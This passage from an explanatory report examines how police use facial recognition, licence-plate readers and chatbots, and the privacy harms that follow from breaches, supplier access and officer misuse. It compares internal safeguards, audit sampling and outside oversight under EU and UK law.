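Facial recognition allows a similar change of purpose. In July 2026, police in Delhi used cameras linked to their databases at a protest site and identified more than 2,500 people with criminal records, according to the OECD's *Delhi Police Use Facial Recognition to Identify Over 2,500* (2026). Police may have had a legitimate interest in some of them. But if police kept the results, someone convicted years ago of an unrelated offence would now also have a record of attending a protest.

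### Suppliers and the people they employ

A police force that buys an AI system may give the supplier's staff access to the data it collects. 404 Media's *City Learns Flock Accessed Cameras in Children's Gymnastics Room* reports that Flock's sales staff opened cameras in a children's gymnastics room, a playground, a school and a pool in Dunwoody, Georgia, to show the product to other police departments. A resident discovered this by obtaining the access logs through a public records request. Private organisations owned some of the cameras and had connected them to the city's real-time crime centre.

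Flock replied that the city had authorised selected employees to give demonstrations and that nobody was spying on children. It agreed to stop using Dunwoody's cameras for demonstrations and to train its staff to choose more public places, such as shop car parks. The city renewed its contract. Because the city had permitted the access, the usual security measures against hacking and password evasion had nothing to detect. The weakness was that a city can let salespeople watch a swimming pool without asking the swimmers.

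Building AI creates another need for access to footage, one that conventional camera systems don't have, because people often label images so that software can learn from them. Flock hired workers in the Philippines through Upwork, a website for freelancers, to review and classify footage that included people and vehicles in the United States. 404 Media's *Flock Uses Overseas Gig Workers to Build its Surveillance AI* revealed this after the company accidentally exposed its training materials online.

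### Open cameras and stolen databases

Access controls don't protect information if someone can bypass them. In December 2025, 404 Media's *Flock Exposed Its AI-Powered Cameras to the Internet. We Tracked Ourselves* reported that at least 60 Flock cameras were streaming to the internet without a password. Anyone who found them could watch live, download 30 days of video and change the settings. A reporter confirmed the live access by standing in front of a camera in California and watching himself on his phone.

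The missing password was an ordinary mistake, but AI made the footage more revealing. These cameras can follow people automatically and zoom in on their faces, and one tracked a man on rollerblades along a path in Georgia. Benn Jordan, who discovered the exposure, used publicly available tools to identify specific people in the footage.

Like Flock's cameras, some Motorola plate readers streamed openly, and a privacy advocate wrote software that copied the plates they filmed into a spreadsheet, according to 404 Media's *Researcher Turns Insecure License Plate Cameras Into Open Source Surveillance Tool*. An outsider could therefore follow a car almost as well as a police officer could.

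In Uzbekistan, the security researcher Anurag Sen found a national plate-reading system online without a password. The exposed data made it possible to follow one driver's journeys between three places over six months, according to Slashdot's *Inside Uzbekistan's Nationwide License Plate Surveillance System*, which quotes the technology site TechCrunch. The Interior Ministry denied that personal data had been publicly accessible and said drivers could see pictures of their own offences only through a unique link on the fine notice, according to Kun.uz's *Interior Ministry responds to reports on alleged vulnerabilities in road camera platform* (2025). That response doesn't explain how anyone could have traced another person's travel over six months.

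Data thefts from two Indian police forces exposed personal details as well as faces. In May 2024 a hacker broke into the facial recognition portal of police in Tamil Nadu, which held more than 6 million records, according to DT Next's *Tamil Nadu police's facial recognition software portal breached*. The News Minute reported that an analysis found over 800,000 exposed lines of data, including addresses and details of criminal cases. The seller asked only two or three dollars for the data. Police data from Telangana also appeared for sale, including the contact details of 200,000 users of a police app, according to Biometric Update. The Telangana data reportedly also included national identity information that the force should not have held.

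In both Indian cases, thieves took stored records, as they might from any database. AI mattered in Tamil Nadu because the police had gathered photographs, names and case numbers in one place so that officers could search by face, which also made the records easier to steal.

### Case details in a chatbot

An officer who pastes a witness statement into a public chatbot gives it to an outside company, even if nobody there ever reads it. In November 2025 the US judge Sara Ellis described body-camera video that showed an immigration agent giving ChatGPT a short description and several images and asking it to write a report (Fortune, 2025). She was mainly concerned about accuracy. The Independent reported that experts also raised privacy concerns, particularly if agents use the public version of ChatGPT. The Department of Homeland Security did not comment on its policies. There is no evidence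 that the company misused the images or that anyone else obtained them.

Police systems can easily miss this kind of disclosure. The officer may be authorised to open the file, so an audit log records nothing unusual. If the officer then copies the text or photographs the screen with a personal phone, the force's log may not record where the information went next. Dorset Police said it had taken no disciplinary proceedings for misuse of AI between January 2023 and May 2026. That could mean nobody there misused it, or that the force couldn't detect the misuse.

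### Harm to victims, witnesses and bystanders

An officer who stalks someone through a police system can control that person's life even when the officer isn't watching. A sheriff's deputy in Wisconsin told The Washington Post that she stayed at home for a week. Her former partner, who was also a colleague, had searched for her licence plate 16 times in one day. Other women began driving relatives' cars. In Kansas, a police lieutenant found the day-care centre that his former wife had kept secret from him out of fear.

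People who turn to the police for protection may be especially vulnerable. An officer in Goodyear, Arizona, searched for a crime victim's license plates 36 times, and police in San Jose, California, fired an officer for allegedly tracking a domestic violence victim on behalf of her abuser, according to the Institute for Justice. Florida police arrested a highway patrol trooper after he sent data from Flock and other sensitive databases to people over Snapchat. One search could endanger the life of a witness or an informant if the results reach someone looking for them. Bystanders usually face less danger, but the open cameras showed strangers where children were playing unattended.

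It is much harder to show that fear of exposure stops people reporting crime. Bakely told The Washington Post that she hadn't felt safe asking for help from the agency her former boyfriend led. When she did apply for a restraining order, a judge refused it because she had no evidence of current stalking. In Pennsylvania, Alexandria Griffith said she repeatedly warned police and prosecutors about her husband, an officer who had looked up her license plate, and that they dismissed her. He later pleaded guilty to stalking. Her case is evidence that officials ignored a report, not that fear prevented one.

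These accounts make it plausible that some victims never come forward, but they can't show how many. Journalists and campaigners learn mostly about people who did complain. The women also had a particular reason to be afraid, because the person tracking them worked for the police. A burglary victim who has heard about Flock may not be reluctant to report the crime. Better evidence would come from comparing how often people report crimes before and after a leak becomes public, in places with and without a leak.

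The evidence on public events is a little more direct but still weak. In the Home Office survey, about a fifth of people said live facial recognition would or might make them avoid a place or spend less time there. But people don't always act as they say they will in surveys, and avoiding a shopping street is different from avoiding a protest. The Delhi operation gives protesters with a criminal record an obvious reason to stay at home, but the number of people police identified doesn't show how many others stayed away.

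## What rules inside a police force protect human control and confidentiality?

Police forces can protect human control by naming who makes each decision and by requiring evidence other than the software's output before an arrest. They can protect confidentiality by collecting less information, deleting it sooner, letting fewer people see it and checking how staff use it. Inspectors and auditors in England and Wales have found that forces don't always follow such rules, and that some investigators don't know them. Human control also conflicts with confidentiality, because anyone who checks a decision has to see the information behind it.

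### What 111 people asked for

Members of the public have suggested many of these safeguards. In interviews about terrorism and cybercrime, Ezzeddine and colleagues asked 111 people in eight countries what police should do to protect them from negative effects of AI. The researchers sorted the resulting 113 recommendations into seven groups.

Some people wanted better training for officers, and lessons in schools about what data police collect. Others proposed technical measures, such as regular evaluations and anonymised data, or legal limits on what police may do with information. Others wanted staff to be carefully vetted and humans to make the final decisions. People concerned with privacy wanted police to collect less data, ask for consent, blur the faces of people who weren't suspects and quickly discard irrelevant information. A few wanted police not to use AI at all. The rest either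 foresaw no harm or thought no safeguard could prevent it.

Recommendations about education and law outnumbered those about privacy, which surprised the researchers. But people averaged only about one recommendation each, and several of the legal and technical ones would also protect personal information. The question was worded as if police use of AI were a given, which may be why so few people proposed stopping it. The research partners in each country also chose whom to recruit, so the answers are more useful as a list of ideas than as a ranking.

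### A named person and independent evidence

The National Police Chiefs' Council has adopted the principle that one trained individual is accountable for the operation and outputs of each AI system, according to *Demystifying the adoption of AI in police forces across England & Wales* (2025), a report by the technology industry body techUK. British Transport Police's register for live facial recognition must similarly record the name and rank of the authorising officer and the commanders for every deployment, which makes it harder for them to shift responsibility for decisions. However, the Gold Commander, who has overall command, may also act as authorising officer and so approve their own operation.

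Making a named person responsible for AI doesn't ensure that they know how their staff use it. Nobody had told the chief constable of West Midlands Police that his staff were using Copilot, so he told Parliament that his force did not use AI.

Detroit's experience shows why the evidence matters more than the number of people who approve a face match. In 2019, the city's police commissioners approved a policy that treated a match only as a lead, according to BridgeDetroit. An analyst had to verify each match, and a supervisor had to approve the verification. Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) reported that the department has said its rules came to include three independent sign-offs. Police still wrongly arrested Porcha Woodruff in February 2023, although she was eight months pregnant and the suspect in the photograph was not visibly pregnant.

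Under the 2024 settlement of Robert Williams's lawsuit, Detroit police officers may no longer hold a photo lineup based on a facial recognition lead alone, according to ACLU (2024). They also may not seek an arrest warrant based only on such a lead and a lineup identification. In Williams's case, a shop employee who had not seen the theft picked him from six photographs, one of which the software had supplied.

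Detroit police ran 28 facial recognition searches in 2024 and nine in 2025, 91% fewer than in 2023. The department attributes the fall to the new rules, which may make searches less useful to detectives because they need other evidence anyway. Only one of the nine searches produced a lead. The department has no figures on how many searches have led to arrests or convictions, so the fall doesn't show how many wrongful arrests the rules prevented or how many offenders they helped to escape.

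A loose version of this rule could still fail, because a detective might count a suspect living near the crime scene as independent evidence, although the same is true of thousands of people. The rule also can't help if officers don't know it. In November 2026, the police inspectorate for England and Wales found that some investigators didn't realise that retrospective matches were intelligence rather than evidence, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. Some didn't make enough further enquiries before acting, and in a few cases officers relied too heavily on the software.

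### Checking the reviewers

Many forces promise that a person will review the software's results. The Metropolitan Police promise this for retrospective facial recognition, and the Australian Federal Police promise it for AI in general, according to APS AI Tracker's *Australian Federal Police* (2026). A reviewer can comply by just clicking "accept", so a force also needs records that show how people reach their decisions.

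At British Transport Police, operators must log every alert and whether they acted on it, and the officer who approaches the person must report what happened. This log would be more useful if operators also gave a short reason for each decision. A reason such as "different ear shape" gives a supervisor something to check against the pictures, unlike "no match". Reasons for accepting an alert matter just as much, because accepted alerts lead to stops. But busy staff can resort to stock phrases, as many American officers did when they searched for licence plates.

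Training can teach reviewers about poor lighting, lookalikes and automation bias. British Transport Police operators take a compulsory course from the software's supplier, and someone must sign them off as competent before they use the live system. The supplier knows the product well but has little reason to dwell on its failures, and attending its course is weak evidence of skill.

A force can also measure how often reviewers disagree with the software. The *IE Facial Recognition Policy Document*, from the Home Office's Immigration Enforcement arm, separates false alerts that an operator rejects on sight from "confirmed" false alerts, which officers discover only after approaching someone. If operators reject 15 false alerts and officers discover another five on the street, operators have caught 75% of the known errors.

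This figure can make a careless reviewer look better than they are. If an operator wrongly rejects an alert for a wanted person, the force records it as a false alert, because nobody stops the person to check. To detect such mistakes, a force could have two reviewers assess a sample of alerts separately, then look closely at any on which they disagree. Both reviewers could still make the same mistake when the resemblance is strong.

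### Suspending a system

British Transport Police's Silver Commander can halt a deployment that is going wrong, but some faults are visible only in results from many people. Wilding and Booth's *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* reports that Essex Police paused live facial recognition after a study found its cameras were significantly more likely to identify Black people than people from other ethnic groups. In tests described in Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial*, the software correctly identified 94% of Black men and 86% of white men at one threshold setting. An officer reviewing alerts could not have noticed this difference, because these identifications were all correct.

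Essex Police's last deployment before the pause was on 26 August 2025. The public learned of the pause in March 2026 from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. By then the force was preparing to resume after a software update and policy revisions, according to Big Brother Watch (2026).

The power to suspend an AI system depends on someone testing the system. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) calls on all forces to test routinely for bias, including bias from the choice of people on a watchlist. A force should also decide in advance which result would make it stop using the system. Otherwise the people who argued for buying the system may be the ones who judge the evidence.

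### Collecting less, deleting early and limiting access

Police can protect confidentiality by recording less, because nobody can steal a record that was never made. British Transport Police tell authorising officers to consider using fewer cameras or a shorter deployment. They also treat hospitals, places of worship, legal advice centres and polling stations as inherently sensitive, because a visit to one can reveal something private. One Dutch participant in the interview study wanted similar limits around people's homes. The disadvantage is that police can't always tell in advance what will matter, since a passer-by who seems irrelevant may later turn out to have witnessed a murder.

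Early deletion reduces how much a dishonest officer or a hacker can find, but it doesn't remove copies already made and may leave the original material. After British Transport Police erase a passer-by's facial template, software could create a new one from the ordinary video that the force may keep. Passers-by therefore also need a rule against searching that video without good reason.

Role-based access lets staff open only the records their job requires. An operator at a camera van doesn't need a suspect's whole criminal history, and an analyst studying burglary patterns rarely needs victims' names. This reduces the number of people who could misuse a record, but it can't stop misuse by those whose role gives them access.

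A written agreement can extend these restrictions to other agencies by stating who may search the data, for what purpose and how long they may keep the results. But a force can't delete a copy from another agency's computer or easily discover that someone there has broken the agreement. British Transport Police warn staff not to treat data protection as a complete barrier to sharing that is necessary and lawful. This makes sense when a life is at risk, but it leaves much to individual judgement.

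AI can sometimes reduce how widely police share personal information. British Transport Police present live facial recognition as an alternative to social media appeals, which show a wanted person's picture publicly.

### Supplier contracts and locally run models

A police force's contract with a supplier should state which of the supplier's employees may see police data, from which countries and for which tasks. It can forbid the supplier to use the data to train AI or in sales demonstrations. It should also apply the same terms to subcontractors, require prompt reports of any breach, and make the supplier delete the data when the contract ends. These terms give the force grounds to sue or cancel after a leak, but they can't make the information secret again. The force also needs a log of what the supplier's staff opened, or it may never learn that they broke the contract.

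Police can assess these risks before a system goes live, but the assessment needs to be thorough. Computer Weekly's *Met Palantir pilot* (2026) found gaps in the Metropolitan Police's data protection assessment for a trial of software from the American company Palantir. The gaps concerned surveillance, transparency and consultation with staff.

A force can avoid some of this exposure by running a language model on its own computers. An officer can then summarise a witness statement without sending it to an outside company. The force must secure and update the model itself, and a hacker who gets into its network may still reach the statement. A local model also doesn't stop an authorised officer from copying the summary.

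It also cannot protect details that staff type into a different chatbot. In November 2025, techUK found no confirmed operational use of generative AI, which produces text or images, in English and Welsh policing. But a month earlier, West Midlands Police had written a report that included a football match that Copilot had invented. techUK relied on public information, which is unlikely to reveal what officers do without permission.

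Handlogten (2026), in *Are your employees using AI tools you haven't approved?*, found no rules on the use of unapproved AI tools in the FBI's June 2026 security policy for criminal justice information. Individual US departments therefore need their own rules. A ban is hard to enforce on personal phones, but officers have less reason to break it if the force gives them an approved tool that meets their needs.

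### Masked video and deliberately blurred statistics

Software can also hide people's identities while police monitor a crowd for dangers such as a crush. UNICRI's *AI4Citizens*, a project with BI Norwegian Business School, studied a hypothetical system that masks each figure in the camera footage, looks for unusual events and alerts an operator. The operator examines the information and decides whether to send a patrol.

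Masking a face doesn't always make a person anonymous. Someone who knows that a particular man leaves a clinic at six every evening may recognise him from the time and place. The unmasked recording could also leak if the force keeps it. But heavy masking may hide whether someone is holding a knife or an umbrella.

Hernández Borges and Baquero Pérez (2023), in *Datos policiales e Inteligencia Artificial*, a Spanish article on police data, also discuss differential privacy, which adds random noise to statistics. A force might publish a count of four domestic abuse calls in a neighbourhood as three or six, so that a reader can't work out whether a particular woman called. Formally, adding or removing one person's record may change the probability of any published result by at most a factor of *e*<sup>ε</sup>. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy but requires more noise. The technique suits crime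 maps and research but not searches for a named suspect, because it is designed to hide whether any one person is in the data.

### How many searches to check

None of these measures stops an authorised person from making an improper search, so forces also need to check how staff use their access. If a force checks each search at random with probability *p*, the chance that it checks at least one of someone's *n* improper searches is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

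| Improper searches | Chance that at least one is checked, at a 1% rate | At a 10% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 100 | 63% | More than 99% |

Random checks are good at catching officers who track someone for months, but they often miss a single search for an address, which can be enough to put someone in danger.

The checker must also recognise that the search was improper. If 10% of searches are checked and checkers recognise only half of the improper ones they see, the chance of catching someone who made ten improper searches is 40%, compared with 65% if checkers recognise them all. An officer who enters "drug investigation" as the reason may go undetected unless the checker opens the case file and looks for the name of the person searched for. Requiring a case number helps, but an officer can enter a real number from an unrelated case.

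Checking files takes time. In Norfolk, Virginia, users ran 230,000 licence-plate searches in two years. Checking 10% of them would mean 11,500 checks a year. At ten minutes each, that would take about 1,900 hours, roughly a full-time job. Checking 1% would take about 190 hours.

A force can use its checking time better by combining random checks with targeted ones. Software can flag repeated searches for one person, searches outside working hours, and searches for people who share an address with a member of staff. Random checks are still necessary because officers can learn which searches the software flags. Someone from another unit should do the checking, and another person should check the checker's searches.

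### How well forces keep their own rules

ICO's *South Wales Police and Gwent Police Data protection audit report* (2025) gave high assurance for the forces' use of both live and retrospective facial recognition. The forces assess every retrospective search afterwards and report the statistics to oversight meetings. However, auditors found that records for live facial recognition documented retention periods inconsistently, which could leave staff unsure when to delete data. The forces agreed to the audit and its scope, which covered compliance with data protection law but not how well officers compare faces.

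By August 2026 the ICO had audited five forces and found that significant improvements were still necessary, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*. The weak areas included senior oversight, staff training, and records of where information came from and who received it. Forces complied better with the rules on live facial recognition than with those on retrospective searches. This may be because live deployments are public events with a commander and a written plan, whereas someone can run a retrospective search from a desk without either.

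The police inspectorate also found forces still holding custody photographs that they should have deleted. A person can therefore appear among possible matches years after police should have removed their photograph.

### When checking exposes more information

Suppose an officer searches for a woman who is secretly giving information about a gang. If the search log records only a case number, a checker can't tell whether the search was proper without opening the file. If it records the full reason, everyone who can read the log may learn that she is an informant. Having a second reviewer, a supervisor and an auditor check the search makes it harder for one officer to abuse the system, but it also means that three more people know about her.

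Checking for discrimination also requires police to record sensitive details. British Transport Police record the perceived age, sex and race of people who trigger alerts. Without this information, the force couldn't tell whether false alerts fell mainly on one group.

Early deletion can also hinder a later review. British Transport Police may review a deployment up to 31 days afterwards, by which time they have normally deleted the biometric data behind its alerts. Reviewers may then have the log and the ordinary video but not the data that produced the match. Police can keep the data for a complaint or investigation, but only if someone raises the problem before it is deleted.

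Police forces could use software to reduce the number of people who see information, but the public may not find this much less intrusive. *UK Public Attitudes to National Security Data Processing* (Powell, Oswald and Janjeva, 2025), a study for the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute, found that people did not see automated processing as inherently less intrusive than human processing. They cared as much about accuracy and fairness as about intrusion, and wanted robust oversight in every setting.

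For *Perceptions of Automated Data Sharing for National Security* (2025), the polling company Savanta interviewed 3,035 UK adults online in late 2024, along with a further 519 people aged 18 to 24. A 33-person citizens' panel also discussed the subject. Most of the study concerned intelligence agencies, and 61% of those polled said they understood the agencies' work only slightly or not at all. People might answer differently about a local police force, for example because they are more likely to know someone who works there.

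Marion Oswald, one of the study's authors, argues that collecting data without consent is always intrusive, even if nobody sees it, according to Computer Weekly's *AI in national security raises proportionality and privacy concerns*. *Computers vs Humans*, by the anti-surveillance campaign group Privacy International, also rejects the distinction between a person and a computer looking at someone's data. By contrast, *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a law review note on American foreign intelligence, argues that the legal test for an automated action should be whether a human can observe the information.

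The two sides are partly talking about different things. If software scans a million messages and shows an officer ten, the rest remain confidential, but everyone whose message was scanned has lost some privacy. Automation may even increase the total intrusion, since no force could pay staff to read a million messages.

### Access in stages

Staged access eases the conflict by showing each person only what they need for their decision. In the crowd-monitoring example, software could examine the video and show an operator a few seconds of masked footage when it detects a possible fight. If the operator can't tell whether anyone is in danger, she could unmask that clip and record why. Only the patrol would receive a description of the people involved. An auditor could later review a log that uses codes instead of names, and open the full records for a random sample of entries or for any that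 look suspicious.

Facial recognition could work similarly. A reviewer can compare two faces without knowing the person's name or alleged offence, and withholding those details keeps them confidential and prevents them from influencing the comparison. But an officer needs to know about any risk of violence before approaching the person, so the system would reveal that risk once the reviewer had accepted the match.

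Each approval stage takes time, and an operator who has to wait for permission during a stabbing may act too late. Police could allow immediate access in an emergency and have someone check each case the next day. If staff start using the emergency exception too freely, the log will at least show how often they use it.

Too little information can also cause mistakes. A reviewer who saw only two photographs had no way of knowing that Angela Lipps lived in Tennessee, more than a thousand kilometres from the frauds in North Dakota. The detective who decides whether to seek a warrant needs that fact and any other evidence that the software may have picked the wrong person.

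## Who outside the police can enforce limits on their use of AI?

Courts and data protection authorities can order police to stop using an AI system, and legislatures can ban it. Far fewer outside bodies have to approve a system before police start using it. In Britain, the government announced a new regulator for police technology in November 2026 but has not yet created it. Advisory ethics panels can raise problems early, but police are free to ignore them. All these bodies can act only if they know a system exists, and police have sometimes used one without telling anyone who could object.

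### Four powers compared

An outside body can have the power to see how a system works, approve it before police use it, stop it, and provide a remedy for people it has harmed.

| Body | See | Approve beforehand | Stop | Provide a remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Can question police chiefs and ministers | Can require a new law first | Can ban a use | Can create rights, but doesn't decide cases |
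| Court | Only once someone brings a case | Only where the law requires a judge's permission | Yes | Yes, including compensation |
| Data protection authority | Can demand documents and inspect | Usually gives advice only | Yes, if police break data protection law | Can order police to correct or delete data |
| Planned UK regulator | Will monitor compliance | Not announced | Could seek a court injunction | Not announced |
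| Local council or police board | What police submit | Yes, where local rules require it | Can withdraw approval or money | Rarely |
| Ethics panel | What police choose to show it | Advice only | No | No |

An outside body can use its power to stop a system only if it knows the system exists. Liberty, a civil liberties group, says in *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), its response to a government consultation, that British police had been secretly running facial recognition searches on the passport database since at least 2019. Journalists revealed the searches in 2024 and later found that officials had judged them "not high risk" and had not asked the Information Commissioner for advice. The commissioner's office could have investigated at any time but had no particular reason to do so.

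### What courts have changed

Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident represented by Liberty, brought what Liberty describes as the world's first legal challenge to police use of live facial recognition. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had broken privacy, data protection and equality law. The force's rules gave officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras, and the force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased.

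The judges did not ban the technology, and they rejected Bridges's argument that its use had been disproportionate. Police then wrote more detailed policies and used the technology far more widely. Liberty considers the new safeguards "at the very best insufficient". Still, the current rules on whom officers may put on a watchlist and where they may place cameras are largely a response to this case.

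In February 2023, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled against laws in Hesse and Hamburg that let police software combine databases to find links between people. The judges objected that the laws allowed such a powerful search without requiring a serious enough danger. They struck down Hamburg's law before police there had used it, and let Hesse keep using its law under temporary restrictions while it wrote a new one.

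Courts can also compensate people, but they usually act years after the harm, and only if someone knows about it and can afford to sue. A passer-by may never learn that a camera scanned her face. People who have been jailed are in a better position to sue, and one case can change the rules for everyone, as Robert Williams's settlement did in Detroit.

### The European Union's ban and its exceptions

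The AI Act, a European Union law passed in 2024, bans police from using live facial recognition or other biometric means to identify people in public, with three exceptions. According to Liberty's summary, police may use these methods to look for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; to try to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack; and to look for suspects in certain serious crimes, such as murder, rape and armed robbery, that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

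A judge or an independent authority must approve each use beforehand. In an emergency, police can start without approval if they request it within 24 hours, but they must stop immediately if the request is refused. Police can't rely on the exceptions until their country has passed a law allowing them to, and that law may be stricter than the Act.

The Act also bans software that uses only a profile of someone's personality or characteristics to predict whether they will commit a crime. Police may still use software to predict where burglaries are likely.

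The Act classifies retrospective facial recognition as "high-risk" but does not forbid it. Police who use it to look for a suspect will need approval from a judge or an administrative authority within 48 hours at the latest. They won't need approval to first identify a potential suspect from facts directly linked to the crime. This exception could cover many ordinary searches, such as identifying a thief from a shop's video.

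### Two reviewers, unless they are police

Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, high-risk systems must also allow effective human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. If the system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent, trained people have separately confirmed it.

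This second rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if requiring two reviewers is disproportionate under EU or national law. A national parliament can therefore exempt its police, even though they are among the people most likely to arrest someone because of a match.

The check can be fairly light even without an exemption. Under an explanatory passage in the Act, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, one reviewer can be the person operating the system, and automatic records of the two verifications could be sufficient.

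If two reviewers each wrongly accept 20% of false matches and judge independently, both will accept only 4%. If the second always copies the first, both will accept 20%. The log will contain two approvals for each accepted match in either case. The real rate would probably fall between these figures, because a close lookalike can fool both people. Requiring a second approval will also make police reject some correct matches. If each reviewer accepts 90% of these and they judge independently, both will accept 81%.

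None of the EU AI Act's high-risk rules applies to police yet. The Act's original bans took effect on 2 February 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The high-risk rules for police were due in August 2026, but in May the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. Only one of those standards had appeared by October. Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) argues that the postponement only delays the Act's excessive demands on high-risk systems and leaves them in place. People whom police wrongly identify, though, must wait 16 months longer for the new safeguards.

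### Automated decisions under European law

Until then, the EU's main rule on human control of police decisions is Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive, a data protection law from 2016. It forbids decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them. A country can allow such decisions by law, but must at least give people the right to have a human intervene.

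The word "solely" leaves a gap, since a decision may fall outside the rule if an officer approves it, even if that officer approves every recommendation. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice narrowed a similar gap in general data protection law. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The same reasoning could cover an officer who routinely accepts matches, but a court would first have to extend it to the police directive.

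National data protection authorities enforce the directive. In 2021 Sweden's authority fined the police 2.5 million kronor for using Clearview AI unlawfully. The same year, Italy's authority objected to a live facial recognition system planned by the interior ministry, because no law provided a sufficient basis for it. The authority was able to act before police used the system only because the ministry had disclosed the plan.

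### What Britain has already changed

Britain has loosened its own version of the rule on automated decisions. Police used to need specific legal authority to make a significant decision about someone entirely by machine. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has generally allowed such decisions if police tell the person and let them object, contest the decision and ask for human intervention. Police can withhold these safeguards if, for example, applying them would harm an investigation, but a person must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable.

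The stricter rule still applies to decisions that use sensitive information, including biometric data that identifies someone. A force therefore can't use the new freedom to let facial recognition software decide by itself whom to detain. The Act counts a decision as solely automated unless a person had "meaningful" involvement. Clicking "accept" without looking shouldn't qualify, although courts have yet to settle how much involvement is enough.

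The same law weakened a protection for confidentiality by removing the legal duty on police to log their reason for consulting or disclosing records in automated systems. The government argued that a dishonest user would be unlikely to record the real reason. But investigators can try to disprove a false reason, as when an officer in Kentucky allegedly labelled searches for his child's mother a drug investigation. Forces can keep asking for reasons, and those that want to catch misuse have good grounds to do so.

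### A British regulator that does not exist yet

The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) asked for views on facial recognition law and promised a response within 12 weeks. It closed on 12 February 2026, and the response appeared on 4 November, almost 38 weeks later.

In *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the Home Office says the government intends to pass a law covering police and other public bodies. A single independent body would take over the work of existing overseers, monitor compliance and enforce standards. A statutory code of practice would set out detailed rules.

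The Home Office's accompanying announcement, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), says the watchdog could stop a force from using a technology, but only "in extreme cases" and through enforcement action that could end in a court injunction. The Information Commissioner's Office can already order a force to stop unlawful data processing without going to court first. The new watchdog could consider more issues, including whether a deployment was justified, but may take longer to stop police.

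Another proposal would restrict facial recognition to places where officers believe wanted people could be present. Central London on a busy Saturday would almost certainly qualify, so the limit will do little to restrict its use unless officers need specific information about whom they expect to find there.

William Webster, the existing Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, broadly supports the plans. But in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (17 November 2026), he asked how the law would define necessity and proportionality, who would judge whether a technology works, and whether the new body would have enough money. He had also seen practice differ between forces during recent deployments. The new rules are to be in the Police Reform Bill, which the government had not yet put before Parliament.

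Members of Parliament can scrutinise police technology in the meantime. The Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026) announced on 25 November that the committee would examine how police use new technology and whether it delivers the intended benefits. Such a committee can make police explain themselves in public, though it can't stop them from using a system. Its earlier inquiry into the Maccabi Tel Aviv ban led a chief constable to correct his claim that his force did not use AI.

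### Liberty's case for binding rules

Liberty welcomed the promise of a dedicated law but wants much tighter limits. It proposes that police get independent approval for every live facial recognition deployment and use the technology only for purposes like those in the AI Act. It also wants to ban live facial recognition at protests. Police could run retrospective searches only for offences serious enough for them to keep a suspect's DNA.

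Police would have to announce deployments 14 days ahead, except in urgent cases. Liberty says forces now often post a notice on social media on the morning of the deployment, which few people see in time to avoid the area.

Liberty's *Demand Limits on Police AI* calls for a properly funded regulator to enforce rules on other police AI, covering both human control and confidentiality. Each AI-assisted decision would have a named person responsible for it and a record of how police reached it. People affected would have a right to know about the decision and challenge it. Systems would need independent testing before use, and binding rules would limit what data police could feed into them.

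Liberty turned to an international network of civil liberties groups for advice on designing the regulator. The network studied nine oversight bodies, including France's data protection authority and Kenya's police watchdog, and concluded that an effective body needs a clear legal mandate, independence, money, expertise and the power to compel compliance. Kenya's watchdog had good legislation but too little money to handle complaints properly. The comparison is useful for design, but the network didn't measure how much any of these bodies reduced misuse.

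Internal rules have often failed when police enforced them on themselves, which strengthens Liberty's case. A new law could still leave gaps if it named only today's technologies or covered only the police. JUSTICE (2026), a law reform charity, wants the law to cover any tool that identifies, monitors or profiles people for law enforcement, including tools that tax and benefits officials use.

### The case for flexibility and secrecy

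The government fears that strict limits would let dangerous people escape. It points to 962 Metropolitan Police arrests in the year to September 2025, for offences including rape. Overall crime in Croydon was 10.5% lower during the camera pilot than the year before, but nobody can tell how much the cameras contributed without a comparison with similar areas.

At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their conditions. Police could defend the stops as a way to protect a large crowd, but they also stopped 79 people whom they did not arrest for a breach. The AI Act's exceptions would probably not allow such a general check.

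Ministers also want rules that can keep up with the technology. If the rules were in an act of Parliament, police might wait years to use a better or less intrusive tool. A code of practice is easier to change, but a future minister could also loosen it with less scrutiny. Parliament could reduce this risk by putting the permitted purposes and the regulator's powers in the act and leaving technical standards to the code.

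Secrecy is sometimes necessary. If police announce two weeks ahead that cameras will be on a particular street, wanted people can stay away. Under the national guidance that Liberty quotes, forces should notify the public "without undermining the objectives of the deployment". Police also have good reason not to discuss an informant or an unsolved case at a public meeting.

But police can keep a plan secret from the public and still show it to a judge. British authorities already do this for the most intrusive surveillance, which needs approval from both a minister and a judicial commissioner. The need for secrecy is therefore a stronger argument against Liberty's 14-day notice than against independent approval.

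Workload is a more serious obstacle. The 256 van deployments recorded in 2024 would have meant about five approval requests a week. If the planned 50 vans each went out three times a week, there would be 150. Reviewing 25,000 retrospective search requests a month at ten minutes each would take more than 4,000 hours. Liberty accepts that independent approval of every retrospective search isn't feasible.

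### Local approval in North America

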